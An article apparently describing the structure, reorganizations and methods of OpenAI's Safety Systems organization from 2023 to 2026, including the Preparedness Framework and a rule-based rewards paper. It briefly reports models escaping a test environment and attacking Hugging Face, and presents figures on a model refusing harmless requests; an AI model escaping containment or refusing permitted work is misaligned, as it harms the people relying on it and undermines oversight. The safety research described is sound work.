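# OpenAI's Safety Systems organization: growth, reorganizations and size, 2023–2025

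## What Safety Systems is and how outsiders know about it

Safety Systems is the organization inside OpenAI that works to make the company's released AI models safe to use. Its staff write the rules for how a model should answer sensitive requests, train models to follow those rules, test new models before launch and build the monitoring that runs afterwards. OpenAI formed it in 2023, after releasing GPT-4. The company called it a "team" in early documents and has more recently called it an "org". *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering*, an OpenAI job posting online in August 2026, describes an "org" that works to ensure that the company's "best models can be safely deployed to the real world".

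OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and for several years it mainly produced papers and demonstrations. In 2020 it started selling access to its language models through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send text to a model and receive text back. It released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use, in November 2022, and GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. Every day, customers now ran into flaws that had previously been a research topic.

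OpenAI already had some experience of this from its API. In writing about misuse of its language models, it described building classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to detect hate speech, harassment, self-harm and other content that broke its policies. It then used the same classifiers to filter training data for later models. It said the wider effects were harder to measure, and that its internal studies of them had often "raised more questions than answers".

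### Four kinds of safety work

Most disagreements about whether OpenAI has invested in safety or neglected it depend on what people mean by "safety", a word used for at least four kinds of work.

The most familiar kind of safety work is enforcing rules against abusive users, which the industry calls trust and safety. If a network of fake news sites uses ChatGPT to write its articles, for example, investigators can trace and close the accounts without changing the model. OpenAI's *Research and releases*, a list of posts on the company's website in November 2026, includes an investigation into influence operations that combined AI with older techniques. OpenAI also advertised for an engineer to build up its trust and safety capabilities, whose duties were to build anti-abuse and content moderation systems and deal with active incidents on the platform.

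Shaping model behaviour means changing the model. A teenager who tells a chatbot about wanting to stop eating has broken no rule, so there is no reason to ban them. Someone has to decide what a good reply would be, write that down so that others can apply it, collect examples, and train and test the model against them. Within Safety Systems, the Model Policy team writes the rules for how models should reply. In a posting for that team, OpenAI listed mental health and teen safety among its main areas, along with catastrophic risk and the safety of models that handle more than text. The Safety Engineering team builds internal software for this work, such as tools for labelling data and reviewing cases where a model failed.

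The Preparedness team, which OpenAI announced in October 2023, tests models for catastrophic capabilities. It studies what a model could help someone do, however well the model behaves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's written policy on these risks, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold in one of these areas when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. A model reaches the Critical threshold when it creates a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a launch. In *Path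 to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time, after concluding that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Research on controlling future systems deals with models that may not exist yet. The best-known example is the work of Superalignment, a team OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI later advertised a job in this kind of research, *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, to study the dangers of AI systems that improve themselves.

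These categories do not match OpenAI's teams exactly. OpenAI advertised the self-improvement job under Safety Systems but described the team as Preparedness, so one job involves two kinds of work that outsiders tend to treat separately. OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Safety* listed Safety Systems, Integrity and Product Policy as separate teams that all contribute to safety, and included detecting fraud and coordinated misuse among the tasks. This suggests, but does not prove, that much of the enforcement work is done outside Safety Systems.

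Claims of growth or decline therefore need to be checked for which kind of safety work they cover. In August 2024 Fortune (2024) quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that people focused on "AGI safety and preparedness" were being "increasingly marginalized". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work.) His complaint concerned catastrophic risks and future systems, so it could be right even if OpenAI hired many people that year to moderate content or write rules for ChatGPT. In December 2023 a short item in The Verge, *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), covered a report that the company had stopped looking for a new head of trust and safety and was replacing the division with Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness. Replacing one unit with three looks like growth, but none of the three had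 the stated purpose of policing users.

OpenAI has at times drawn similar distinctions. Aleksander Madry, the first head of Preparedness, told the US Senate in a written statement that work on catastrophic risk was "just one piece" of the company's approach. The other pieces he listed included work on bias, misuse and hallucination (when a model presents false statements as fact).

### Who does the work, who advises and who oversees

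A second source of confusion is that bodies with very different powers have "safety" in their names. A team consists of employees who work full time running evaluations, training models and writing code. Under OpenAI's original policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, the Preparedness team carried out research, evaluations, monitoring and forecasting, and gathered proposals for safeguards from Safety Systems, Security and other teams. It put the results into regular reports. Headcounts of safety staff cover people in teams like these.

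The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. Under the 2025 version of the framework, the group reviews two documents before a launch it covers. The Capabilities Report describes what the model can do, and the Safeguards Report describes the protections and the evidence that they work. The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

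The final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the CEO or a person the CEO designates. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. It can decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI specified that the group cannot "filibuster". Employees can request a summary of the group's recommendation on a launch, including whether it objected. The public cannot, though OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

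The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board, above the CEO. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders brief it on the safety evaluations of major models, and together with the full board it can delay a release. Its remit is much wider than the Advisory Group's. In an Associated Press interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues". One example in the article was a chatbot so badly designed that it damages people's mental health. The committee is now part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit. When the foundation appointed the researcher Paul Christiano to the committee in September 2026, it described the committee's authority as extending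 across all of OpenAI, including the business.

Kolter testified in court that the committee had used this authority to delay model releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's corporate restructuring. The committee's few directors cannot test a model themselves, so they depend on what the teams find and what management passes on to them. OpenAI could give the committee more power in the same month that it cut the teams.

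It can be hard to tell from outside which of these bodies has acted. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed development of Astra because of the model's hacking ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted that the company had not said who made the decision.

### What outsiders can see

OpenAI does not publish an organization chart, so outsiders have to piece one together from company posts, staff farewell notes, job postings, leaked memos and sworn testimony.

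Company posts are the best source for names and dates, and for what OpenAI wanted people to believe. They record the start of teams and roles much better than the end. OpenAI introduced the Preparedness team with a post that named Madry as its leader, but made no public announcement when it moved him to other work the following year. Policy documents set out what should happen, which may differ from what did. The Preparedness Framework is good evidence that the Advisory Group is supposed to receive a Safeguards Report, but not that it received one for a given model. Policies also go out of date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework after its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

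That same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. A spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. OpenAI had not previously named the executive to whom the work reported. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. The two accounts agree on most of the facts, including that separate people now led separate subjects, but the company's statement did not settle whether that arrangement still counts as a team.

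OpenAI reuses text across job postings, so a posting may not reflect how the company was organized when it appeared. *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* was online on 10 August, after the reported closure, and still described "the Preparedness team" in the present tense, under the heading of Safety Systems. The opening sentence of the 2026 Safety Engineering posting also appears in an older advertisement for a safety research scientist, except that the older one has "team" where the newer one has "org". Other postings repeat the sentence about "fostering a culture of trust and transparency", including one from 2024 for a Safety Reasoning Research team.

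Stock phrases like these are almost useless as evidence of what an organization was doing in a given year. The single changed word is better evidence, since somebody had to edit it. Postings also show the names of teams and where OpenAI placed them. They are a poor guide to size, because a posting shows that the company wanted to hire someone, not whether it did.

Farewell notes come from people who know the work at first hand and no longer need to please a manager. The most quoted is by Jan Leike, who led Superalignment with Ilya Sutskever. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike was better placed to judge how the company treated Superalignment than to judge the teams working on ChatGPT. Friendly notes are biased too, because departing leaders like to mention what they built. The best-known figure for the size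 of Safety Systems comes from the note that Lilian Weng, its first head, wrote when she left in November 2024.

Leaked memos show what managers tell their own staff, which is often more specific than what they tell the public. The main source on the reorganization of July 2026 is a memo by Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, which Wired obtained and other outlets retold. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* relayed its main points, including that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, a research executive, and that Jain would be interim head of Safety Systems. Readers see the passages a journalist chose from a memo meant to present the change in a good light. Because the memo dates from the day of the reorganization, it also cannot show how the new arrangement worked in practice.

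Sworn testimony is the strongest evidence because a witness who lies risks prosecution. In the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Kolter listed the company's safety groups. The Verge summarized the list in *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*: Safety Systems for guardrails and evaluations, Preparedness for its framework, an alignment team, Model Policy, and other teams for investigations. This is the closest thing the public has to an official organization chart, but it conflicts with OpenAI's job postings, which place both Preparedness and Model Policy inside Safety Systems.

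Kolter was probably using the name in a narrow sense. A director answering a lawyer's questions has little reason to trace reporting lines, and The Verge's version is a paraphrase. OpenAI's own documents are consistent with either a narrow or a broad sense. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists the Head of Safety Systems and the Head of Preparedness as separate posts. But its December 2025 job posting for a Head of Preparedness opened with a description of the Safety Systems team.

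OpenAI's own page about Safety Systems is gone. By November 2026 its address led to *Research and releases*, a list of 56 posts on topics ranging from teen protections to the monitoring of misaligned models, with no description of any team. The old address for Preparedness now leads to *Safety at every step*, a general page for the public about how OpenAI teaches and tests its models.

The earlier descriptions survive only in dated copies, many of them on job sites that reprint OpenAI's postings. A 2025 reprint of OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Safety Engineering* contains an older description, in which Safety Systems builds on the company's "practical alignment work and applied safety efforts" to find lasting solutions for deploying its most advanced models. Such copies show that the wording was in circulation on a certain date, but not when OpenAI wrote it or whether it still described the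 team accurately.

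## 2023: Safety Systems is formed after GPT-4

Lilian Weng's farewell note of November 2024 gives the fullest account of how Safety Systems began. Weng had worked on applied AI research at OpenAI since 2021. She recalled that after GPT-4's release in March 2023, the company asked her to build a dedicated safety systems team. The dated documents from 2023 are consistent with her account.

OpenAI does not seem to have announced the team when it started. The earliest dated public mention is from 15 August 2023, when Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator* introduced Weng as OpenAI's "head of safety systems". The team, or at least her title, therefore dates from the five months after GPT-4's release. In a late October update for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) listed Safety Systems among its existing efforts rather than among the "two new teams" it was creating, Superalignment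 and Preparedness.

### What existed before

Weng's team inherited tools and practices from OpenAI's several years of selling access to its models. OpenAI's first risk assessments had emphasized influence operations. It then found API customers producing spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies, among other abuses. In August 2022 it released the Moderation endpoint, a free service for developers who build on its models. The service uses classifiers to assess whether text is sexual, hateful or violent, or promotes self-harm. Alongside *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022), OpenAI published a technical paper on the method and the dataset it had used for evaluation.

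OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more serious dangers too, mostly with the help of outsiders. Expert testers put questions about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making the answers less accurate. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to let someone build such a weapon. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources without help, and found them ineffective at it. After outside security experts tried the model on hacking tasks, OpenAI trained it to refuse malicious hacking requests and expanded its monitoring.

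OpenAI and Microsoft already ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve either company's release of any model above a certain level of capability. GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. The board ruled only on releases, not on whether to train a model.

### The trust and safety team loses its head

The other predecessor was the trust and safety team. Dave Willner had led it since February 2022, after working at Facebook and Airbnb. In July 2023 he announced that he was leaving, citing the strain that "a super intense job" put on a family with young children, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's head of trust and safety steps down* (2023). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, temporarily took over direct management of the team, and Willner agreed to advise until the end of the year. The US Federal Trade Commission had just opened an investigation into OpenAI, but Willner's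 farewell post did not mention it, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI's Head of Trust and Safety Steps Down for Advisory Role*.

OpenAI said it wanted a "technically-skilled lead" to replace him. According to the fuller statement in The Verge's *OpenAI loses its trust and safety leader*, this person would focus on designing and building "systems that ensure the safe use and scalable growth of our technology". Weng does not appear to have been the replacement, although her job was close to that description and Semafor was using her title less than four weeks later. None of the three July articles mentions Safety Systems, and OpenAI kept looking for someone else while she was running it.

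The link appears only in December. That month The Information's *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom* reported that OpenAI had "quietly abandoned" its months-long search in the weeks after Sam Altman's return as CEO. The board had dismissed Altman in November and reinstated him within days. The Verge's item on this report, *OpenAI split its trust and safety team*, said OpenAI was "creating" Safety Systems and two other teams to replace the division.

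The chronology in that item cannot be right, because all three teams existed by the end of October. More plausibly, OpenAI decided in December not to rebuild trust and safety under a new head and left its work to existing teams. Most of that work would have gone to Safety Systems. The Information said Willner's old team was responsible for preventing OpenAI's models and products from producing disinformation, hate speech and other harmful content. Superalignment did not work on these problems, and Preparedness dealt with catastrophic risks.

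The two groups had already worked closely together before Willner left. On the day of the Semafor interview, OpenAI published *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023), Weng's first public work as head of Safety Systems. She wrote it with her colleagues Vik Goel and Andrea Vallone, and they thanked Willner in the acknowledgements. They proposed giving GPT-4 a written content policy and letting it make the moderation decisions. A company could then revise a policy in hours instead of months, with less work for human moderators. Weng told Semafor that she wanted to see more people running "their trust and safety, and moderation" in this way.

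Some of Safety Systems' growth in 2023 probably came from taking over work that another team had been doing. OpenAI has not published how many people, if any, moved with that work.

### Three teams on one spectrum

Preparedness was very small when OpenAI announced it just before the UK summit. *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by an OpenAI employee, named two early members besides Madry. In December, Madry was still telling an audience of researchers, "We need more of you."

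OpenAI also used a competition to find recruits and ideas. It offered $25,000 in API credits to each of up to ten people who described the most plausible unusual ways to cause a catastrophe with its models. Hundreds of people entered. The winning entries included plans for setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country and for interfering with patients' medication doses.

OpenAI now had three safety teams, and it published a graphic to explain how they differed. According to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*, Safety Systems dealt with current models, Preparedness with frontier models (the most capable ones under development) and Superalignment with future superintelligent ones.

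Madry explained the division differently. In a talk on 9 December, *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023), he described safety as a spectrum. Safety Systems dealt with "bad people exploiting our systems" at one end, Superalignment with "bad AIs doing bad things to people" at the other, and his own team with "bad people doing bad things with AI" in between. In his written statement to a Senate forum three days earlier (2023), he also described a spectrum, from near-term to longer-term risks, but named no safety team except Preparedness.

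Safety Systems and Preparedness are hard to distinguish in these phrases because both are about people misusing AI, but their actual work was easier to tell apart. If someone asked ChatGPT for help making a pathogen, for example, Safety Systems would train the model to refuse and build the monitoring that catches repeated attempts. Preparedness would measure whether a model's answers could really help such a person, and forecast when future models' answers might. Madry's scheme also leaves out a large part of Safety Systems' work, which was to keep chatbots from giving terrible advice to users who have no bad intentions.

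OpenAI was much more specific about resources for Superalignment than for the other two. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 and set a goal of solving superintelligence alignment within four years. OpenAI gave no figures for Safety Systems in the same document. The three-way division lasted until May 2024, when, Fortune (2024) reported, the company dissolved Superalignment and moved its remaining members to other research.

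### The first Preparedness Framework

When OpenAI announced Preparedness, it said the team would write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". The employee who advertised the team's jobs called it "our version of an RSP". An RSP, or responsible scaling policy, is a developer's promise to add stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. OpenAI said in its summit update that it avoided the word "scaling" because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without making it much bigger. On 18 December 2023 it published a beta version of the policy, called the Preparedness Framework.

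OpenAI chose four categories of risk to track: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It described them as the smallest set of tripwires that would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably foresee. OpenAI put tests for deception under persuasion and tests of a model's ability to do AI research under autonomy. A separate process was meant to look for dangers that nobody had thought of. About 70% of the entrants in the competition had emphasized persuasion, which is not a category in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

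Each category had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, for example, a Low model is useful only for tasks such as translation, while a Medium model makes a skilled attacker markedly faster, perhaps twice as fast. The conditions for the upper two levels, in shortened form, were these:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Develops high-value attacks on well-defended targets without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity, across all software |
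| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Lets someone with basic training in the field create a threat, or an expert develop a new one | Lets anyone create a known threat, or an expert develop a highly dangerous new one |
| Persuasion | Matches a person able to change opinion across a whole country | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
| Model autonomy | Completes open-ended, novel machine learning work that is a significant step towards self-improvement | Survives and copies itself in the wild, escapes with its own weights, or does AI research unaided |

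The Preparedness team would score every model in each category before and after mitigation. For the first score, it would test the model at its most dangerous, without safeguards and with carefully chosen prompts and extra training for the particular misuse. It would repeat these tests during training, including whenever the effective computing power had more than doubled. For the second score, it would run the same tests with safeguards in place, which might include training the model to refuse, removing dangerous material from its training data or releasing it only to trusted users.

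Two scores are necessary because safeguards work only while OpenAI controls the model. Someone who steals the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can remove the refusals. The first score determined how well OpenAI had to guard the model, and the second determined what OpenAI could do with it.

The rules followed from the scores, and a single category was enough to trigger them:

- If a model scored High or above before mitigation, OpenAI had to strengthen security against theft.
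- OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below after mitigation.
- OpenAI could continue to develop a model only if it scored High or below after mitigation. Work that made the model safer could go on regardless.

A dangerous model could thus still reach the public if its safeguards were good enough. Realistic testing after mitigation was therefore important, but the beta version contained few details about it. The results in its sample scorecard were all invented, with "X%" in place of numbers. One sample test would compare how well biologists with doctorates wrote instructions for producing a dangerous agent when they had only a search engine and when they also had GPT.

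### The Safety Advisory Group and the place of Safety Systems

In the beta version, the Preparedness team would send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leadership and the board. The advisory group's chair, who made its final decisions, would forward each case to the leadership with draft next steps. The board would automatically receive the same documents and could reverse the leadership's decision.

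OpenAI illustrated the process with a hypothetical case. The Preparedness team discovers a better prompting technique, forecasts that a model in training will reach Critical risk in cybersecurity within six months, and asks for a fast-track review. The advisory group accepts the evidence and the CEO agrees, so OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards bring the risk down to High. The company also strengthens its security against theft of the model, and outside auditors check the result before training resumes. The example does not cover a case where the CEO rejects the group's advice. Under the written rules, only the board could then have overruled the CEO.

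Unlike the Deployment Safety Board, the new system also covered training, but the new group could only advise, and all its members were insiders. When a listener at the December talk objected that people who choose to work at OpenAI are a biased sample, Madry answered that the group existed to guide internal decisions and that outside views would come through other means, such as red teaming and audits. He added, "I really don't like groupthink." He also said the group would include people from product and research as well as from the three safety teams. This widened the range of views but also brought in people whose main work was to build and sell the models.

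The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was pleased that the document existed and thought it better than expected. He found it vague in places, and thought the Critical thresholds and the High threshold for autonomy were too high. The table shows why the Critical thresholds worried him, since a company that waits for proof that a model can escape with its own weights may get that proof too late. Mowshowitz also wrote that the framework would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit and did not game the measurements.

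At the end of 2023, the framework mentioned Safety Systems three times, each time as a separate team that Preparedness would have to work with. Safety Systems would propose safeguards, contribute test results to the scorecard, and work with Preparedness on systems for monitoring and investigating misuse after release.

Preparedness could report that a model was too dangerous to release, but it depended on larger teams to make the model safer. When Preparedness moved into Safety Systems in 2024, the tests and many of the safeguards became part of the same organization. The move also made Safety Systems bigger without OpenAI having to hire anyone, so headcounts from after the move are not directly comparable with those from 2023.

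## 2024–2025: What the teams inside Safety Systems did

By spring 2024 OpenAI was hiring for several named teams within Safety Systems. Its job postings describe the teams' duties, and its research papers show some of their work. The papers don't say which team each author belonged to, so matching a paper to a team takes some guesswork.

### The teams and their duties

Human-AI Interaction, which OpenAI later renamed Model Policy, wrote the rules for model behaviour, and Model Safety Research worked on making models follow them. In a posting online in April 2024, OpenAI listed four main problems for Model Safety Research: enforcing detailed safety policies without making the model less helpful, resisting people who try to trick it, protecting privacy and security, and making the model trustworthy where mistakes are dangerous. OpenAI's *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training*, online in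 October 2026, covers the same problems in almost the same words, so the work seems to have continued under another name. The job includes adding new safety methods to OpenAI's main model training, so these researchers change the models the public uses as well as writing papers.

The Safety Oversight Research team develops AI models that monitor other AI systems for misuse and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions), according to OpenAI's job posting *Researcher, Safety Oversight*. The team also designs red-teaming pipelines, which attack OpenAI's safeguards to find weak points, and tries to improve models' reasoning about human values. Judging by that last task, Safety Oversight may be the successor of the 2024 Safety Reasoning Research team, but the posting does not mention the older team.

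By June 2026 OpenAI was also seeking a technical lead for a broader Safety Research team. The job posting, *Technical Lead, Safety Research*, listed tests that could reveal a model's hidden goals and ways for people to supervise AI on long-running tasks. Neither problem appears in the 2024 Model Safety Research posting.

The Trustworthy AI team studies the effects of AI on society. Examples in OpenAI's *Researcher, Trustworthy AI* include the effects of people treating AI as if it were human and methods for letting the public influence a model's values. The team also works on checks by outsiders and turns the outsiders' findings into tests that OpenAI can run itself.

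In the job posting *Fullstack Engineer, Safety Engineering*, OpenAI sought an engineer to build internal tools for model policy staff, especially for work on mental health and protecting vulnerable users. The tools were meant to shorten the time between finding a safety problem and fixing it, and OpenAI hoped to turn some of them into products for outside developers.

OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* describes a program manager who records each release's risks, the protections against them, the monitoring plans and the open decisions before launch, and follows them through to a review afterward.

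All of these copies except the Model Safety Research posting were online in 2026, so the papers are better evidence of what the teams did in 2024 and 2025.

### Human-AI Interaction becomes Model Policy

OpenAI's advertisement for a *Model Policy Manager*, posted on 22 March 2024, places the job in Human-AI Interaction. A version of the same advertisement online in August 2025 places it in Model Policy, so OpenAI renamed its rule-writing team at some point between those dates.

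The two descriptions are nearly identical. Both state that the team "aligns model behavior with desired human values and norms", and both have the slogan "We co-design policy with models and for models." In both, the new employee would work inside the research teams and directly influence model training. OpenAI made only a few substantive edits:

| | March 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Human-AI Interaction | Model Policy |
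| Example topics | Misinformation and health | Dangerous information and mental health |
| Use of the team's taxonomies (systems for classifying harms) | Collecting data and building classifiers | Collecting data, shaping model behaviour and monitoring |
| Experience wanted | Product policy, philosophy, linguistics, moral reasoning | Research on language models, machine learning, technology policy, moral reasoning |

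The edits suggest a shift from conventional content moderation towards training models. In 2024 OpenAI wanted experience with policies for both human reviewers and model training. By 2025 it wanted someone who understood the difficulty of enforcing policies through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's replies and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Only the new version mentions preventing catastrophic risk. By August 2026 the team description had changed further, and OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* advertisement was for a specialist in biological and chemical risks.

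The postings suggest that one team kept doing roughly the same job under a new name, with its subjects shifting as models became more capable. A renaming like this can look like a new team, particularly to someone counting team names.

### From policy text to training signal

In the 2024 posting, OpenAI asked applicants how to write a taxonomy that "lay people, AI researchers and AI models" could all understand and use at once. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) showed one way to do it. Weng, the researcher Johannes Heidecke, and Andrea Vallone, who headed Model Policy until 2025, were among the co-authors. The paper includes a simplified example policy, explicitly described as not OpenAI's real one, with enough detail to follow a single rule through most of the process. The rule below concerns users who mention self-harm.

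The policy begins by sorting requests. The model should comply when someone asks for a short story in which a character dies by suicide, or for help classifying a text about self-harm. If the user expresses a wish to die or asks for a method, the model should give a "soft refusal", in which it acknowledges the person's feelings, declines to help with self-harm and gently encourages them to seek help. For requests such as malicious code, it should give a "hard refusal", which consists of a brief apology and a statement that it cannot help.

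People can apply a rule like this with some training, but a computer needs a more exact version. Mu and colleagues broke the policy into 21 true-or-false statements about a reply, such as "Contains an apology acknowledging the user's emotional state." A good soft refusal must contain such an apology and encourage the user to seek professional help, and it must not judge, insult or threaten the user.

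One proposition is that the ideal reply does not provide links or other specific resources. In one of their experiments, some raters had preferred replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. The raters' preference was reasonable, but their instructions had not addressed the issue.

A separate language model, the grader, then estimates the probability that each proposition is true of a given reply. The researchers labelled 518 replies by hand, including 118 to requests that called for a soft refusal, and rewrote the grader's instructions until its answers matched their labels well. The largest grader matched the labels 93.6% of the time on average, and the smallest 43.8%. The largest recognized an empathetic apology 98% of the time, but gentle encouragement to seek help only 88% of the time.

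The grader's answers become part of the reward, the score that training tries to maximize. During reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, receives a score for each one and gradually produces more replies of the kind that score well. OpenAI already had a reward model, trained on human preferences, that scored helpfulness alone. Mu and colleagues added a second term to it:

R_total(p, c) = R_helpful(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + w₂φ₂(p, c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p, c)

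Here *p* is the prompt, *c* is the model's reply, or completion, each φ is a feature of the reply, and each *w* is that feature's weight. The rule-based reward is the sum of the weighted features. Some features are the probabilities of single propositions. The others are the probabilities that the reply belongs to each of five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed", which the researchers calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions and scaling the results. When the right response was a soft refusal, the reward used 23 features.

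In one variant of the method, the researchers set the class weights by hand: 1 for ideal, ⅓ for acceptable with flaws in style, −⅓ for unacceptable or illogical, and −1 for disallowed. To see the effect, suppose a user in despair asks for a method of suicide, and the model writes three possible replies. The helpfulness scores and class probabilities in this example are invented.

| Reply | Helpfulness score | Class probabilities | Rule-based reward | Total |
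|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathizes, declines, gently suggests help | 0.2 | 0.9 ideal, 0.1 flawed style | 0.9 + 0.03 = 0.93 | 1.13 |
| Sympathizes, declines, gives a US hotline number | 0.3 | 0.1 ideal, 0.8 flawed style, 0.1 unacceptable | 0.1 + 0.27 − 0.03 = 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Answers the question | 1.0 | 0.95 disallowed, 0.05 unacceptable | −0.95 − 0.02 = −0.97 | 0.03 |

The helpfulness score measures only whether the user got what they asked for, so on its own it would rank the worst reply highest. Adding the rule-based term reverses the ranking.

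In the main experiments, Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to examples instead of setting them by hand. For each prompt, they generated four synthetic replies of known quality and looked for weights that ranked them correctly. For any better reply *a* and worse reply *b*, the penalty was max(0, 1 + R_total(*b*) − R_total(*a*)), so it was zero only when the better reply scored at least 1 point higher. In the table, the best reply scores 1.1 points higher than the worst, so that pair has no penalty. It scores only 0.5 points higher than the hotline reply, so the fitting process would keep adjusting the weights. The fitting takes a few minutes on an ordinary laptop.

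### How well rule-based rewards worked

Mu and colleagues compared three models about the size of GPT-4. They trained the first only to be helpful. They trained the second with additional human safety data, for which experienced annotators rated four replies to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. They trained the third with the rule-based rewards and synthetic examples, using only the 518 hand-labelled replies as human safety data.

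Researchers who knew the policy well then judged the models' replies without knowing which model had written them. They measured how often a model avoided unsafe content and how often it answered a harmless request instead of refusing. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of these two rates, an average that is low if either one is low.

| Training | Avoided unsafe content | Answered harmless requests | F1 |
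|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety feedback | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The human feedback made the model too cautious. After the first training run with human data, the model refused every harmless request in the evaluation, because too few of the training examples had marked a needless refusal as bad. This happened even though the human safety data was only about 1% of the reward model's data. The researchers had to add refusals with low ratings to get a usable model to compare with their own. Even the improved version declined, for instance, to discuss stealing a base in baseball.

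Whether an F1 score of 97.1 rather than 91.7 means a safer model depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. F1 counts an unsafe reply and a needless refusal as equally bad, and on that measure even the model trained without any safety data beat the one trained with human feedback. On a separate set of 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, the model trained with human feedback avoided unsafe content 99.8% of the time, against 96.0% for rule-based rewards and 69.3% for helpfulness alone. That more cautious model would be the better choice for requests about weapons, but its refusal of about one harmless request in seven would be hard to accept in an ordinary chatbot.

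The F1 figures also don't cover the self-harm rule, because the human evaluation had 283 harmless prompts and 70 that called for a hard refusal, but none that called for a soft one. In a separate automated evaluation, Mu and colleagues included 185 soft-refusal prompts and found that the style of the model's soft refusals was poor. They improved it by training the model on about four times as many soft-refusal prompts, without harming its other safety behaviour.

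They also pointed out that the method suits explicit rules and would be harder to apply to something like essay quality. It replaces some human judgment with a model's, which could magnify the model's biases. It also scores one reply at a time, so it cannot measure what happens to a vulnerable person who talks to a chatbot every night for months.

### Monitoring and revising the rule

These experiments took place before any release. After a release, OpenAI also has to find the conversations where the rule fails. The December 2024 system card for o1 lists moderation models, which check for the most egregious content, as a protection o1 inherited from earlier models (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI's Moderation endpoint already had a category for self-harm. The monitors that Safety Oversight builds are a later, more ambitious version of the same idea, because they look for new patterns of misuse as well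 as known ones.

Monitoring can also supply material for the next round of training. Mu and colleagues used a moderation model to find safety-related conversations, which then served as training prompts. If reviewers found the model lecturing people who mention self-harm, Model Policy could clarify the rule, and researchers could add a proposition about lecturing, label some new examples, refit the weights and train again. With human ratings, they might have to rewrite the instructions, discard old ratings and pay for new ones. Mu and colleagues considered faster updates one of the main advantages of their method.

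The published documents do not show how long a revision took or how many conversations staff reviewed. OpenAI's June 2026 posting for Safety Engineering listed reducing the "time-to-fix for safety issues" as part of the job, which suggests that the process still had delays.

### Deliberative alignment

With rule-based rewards, the grader is given the policy, but the model in training has to work it out from the scores it receives. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI introduced a method that teaches the model the text of the policy. Melody Guan and 14 colleagues, including Vallone, Heidecke and Saachi Jain, wrote the paper on the method. OpenAI explained in *Deliberative alignment* (2024) that models often failed because they had to answer instantly and could only infer the rules from large numbers of examples.

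The method depends on chain of thought, the written reasoning that models such as o1 produce before an answer. It has four steps:

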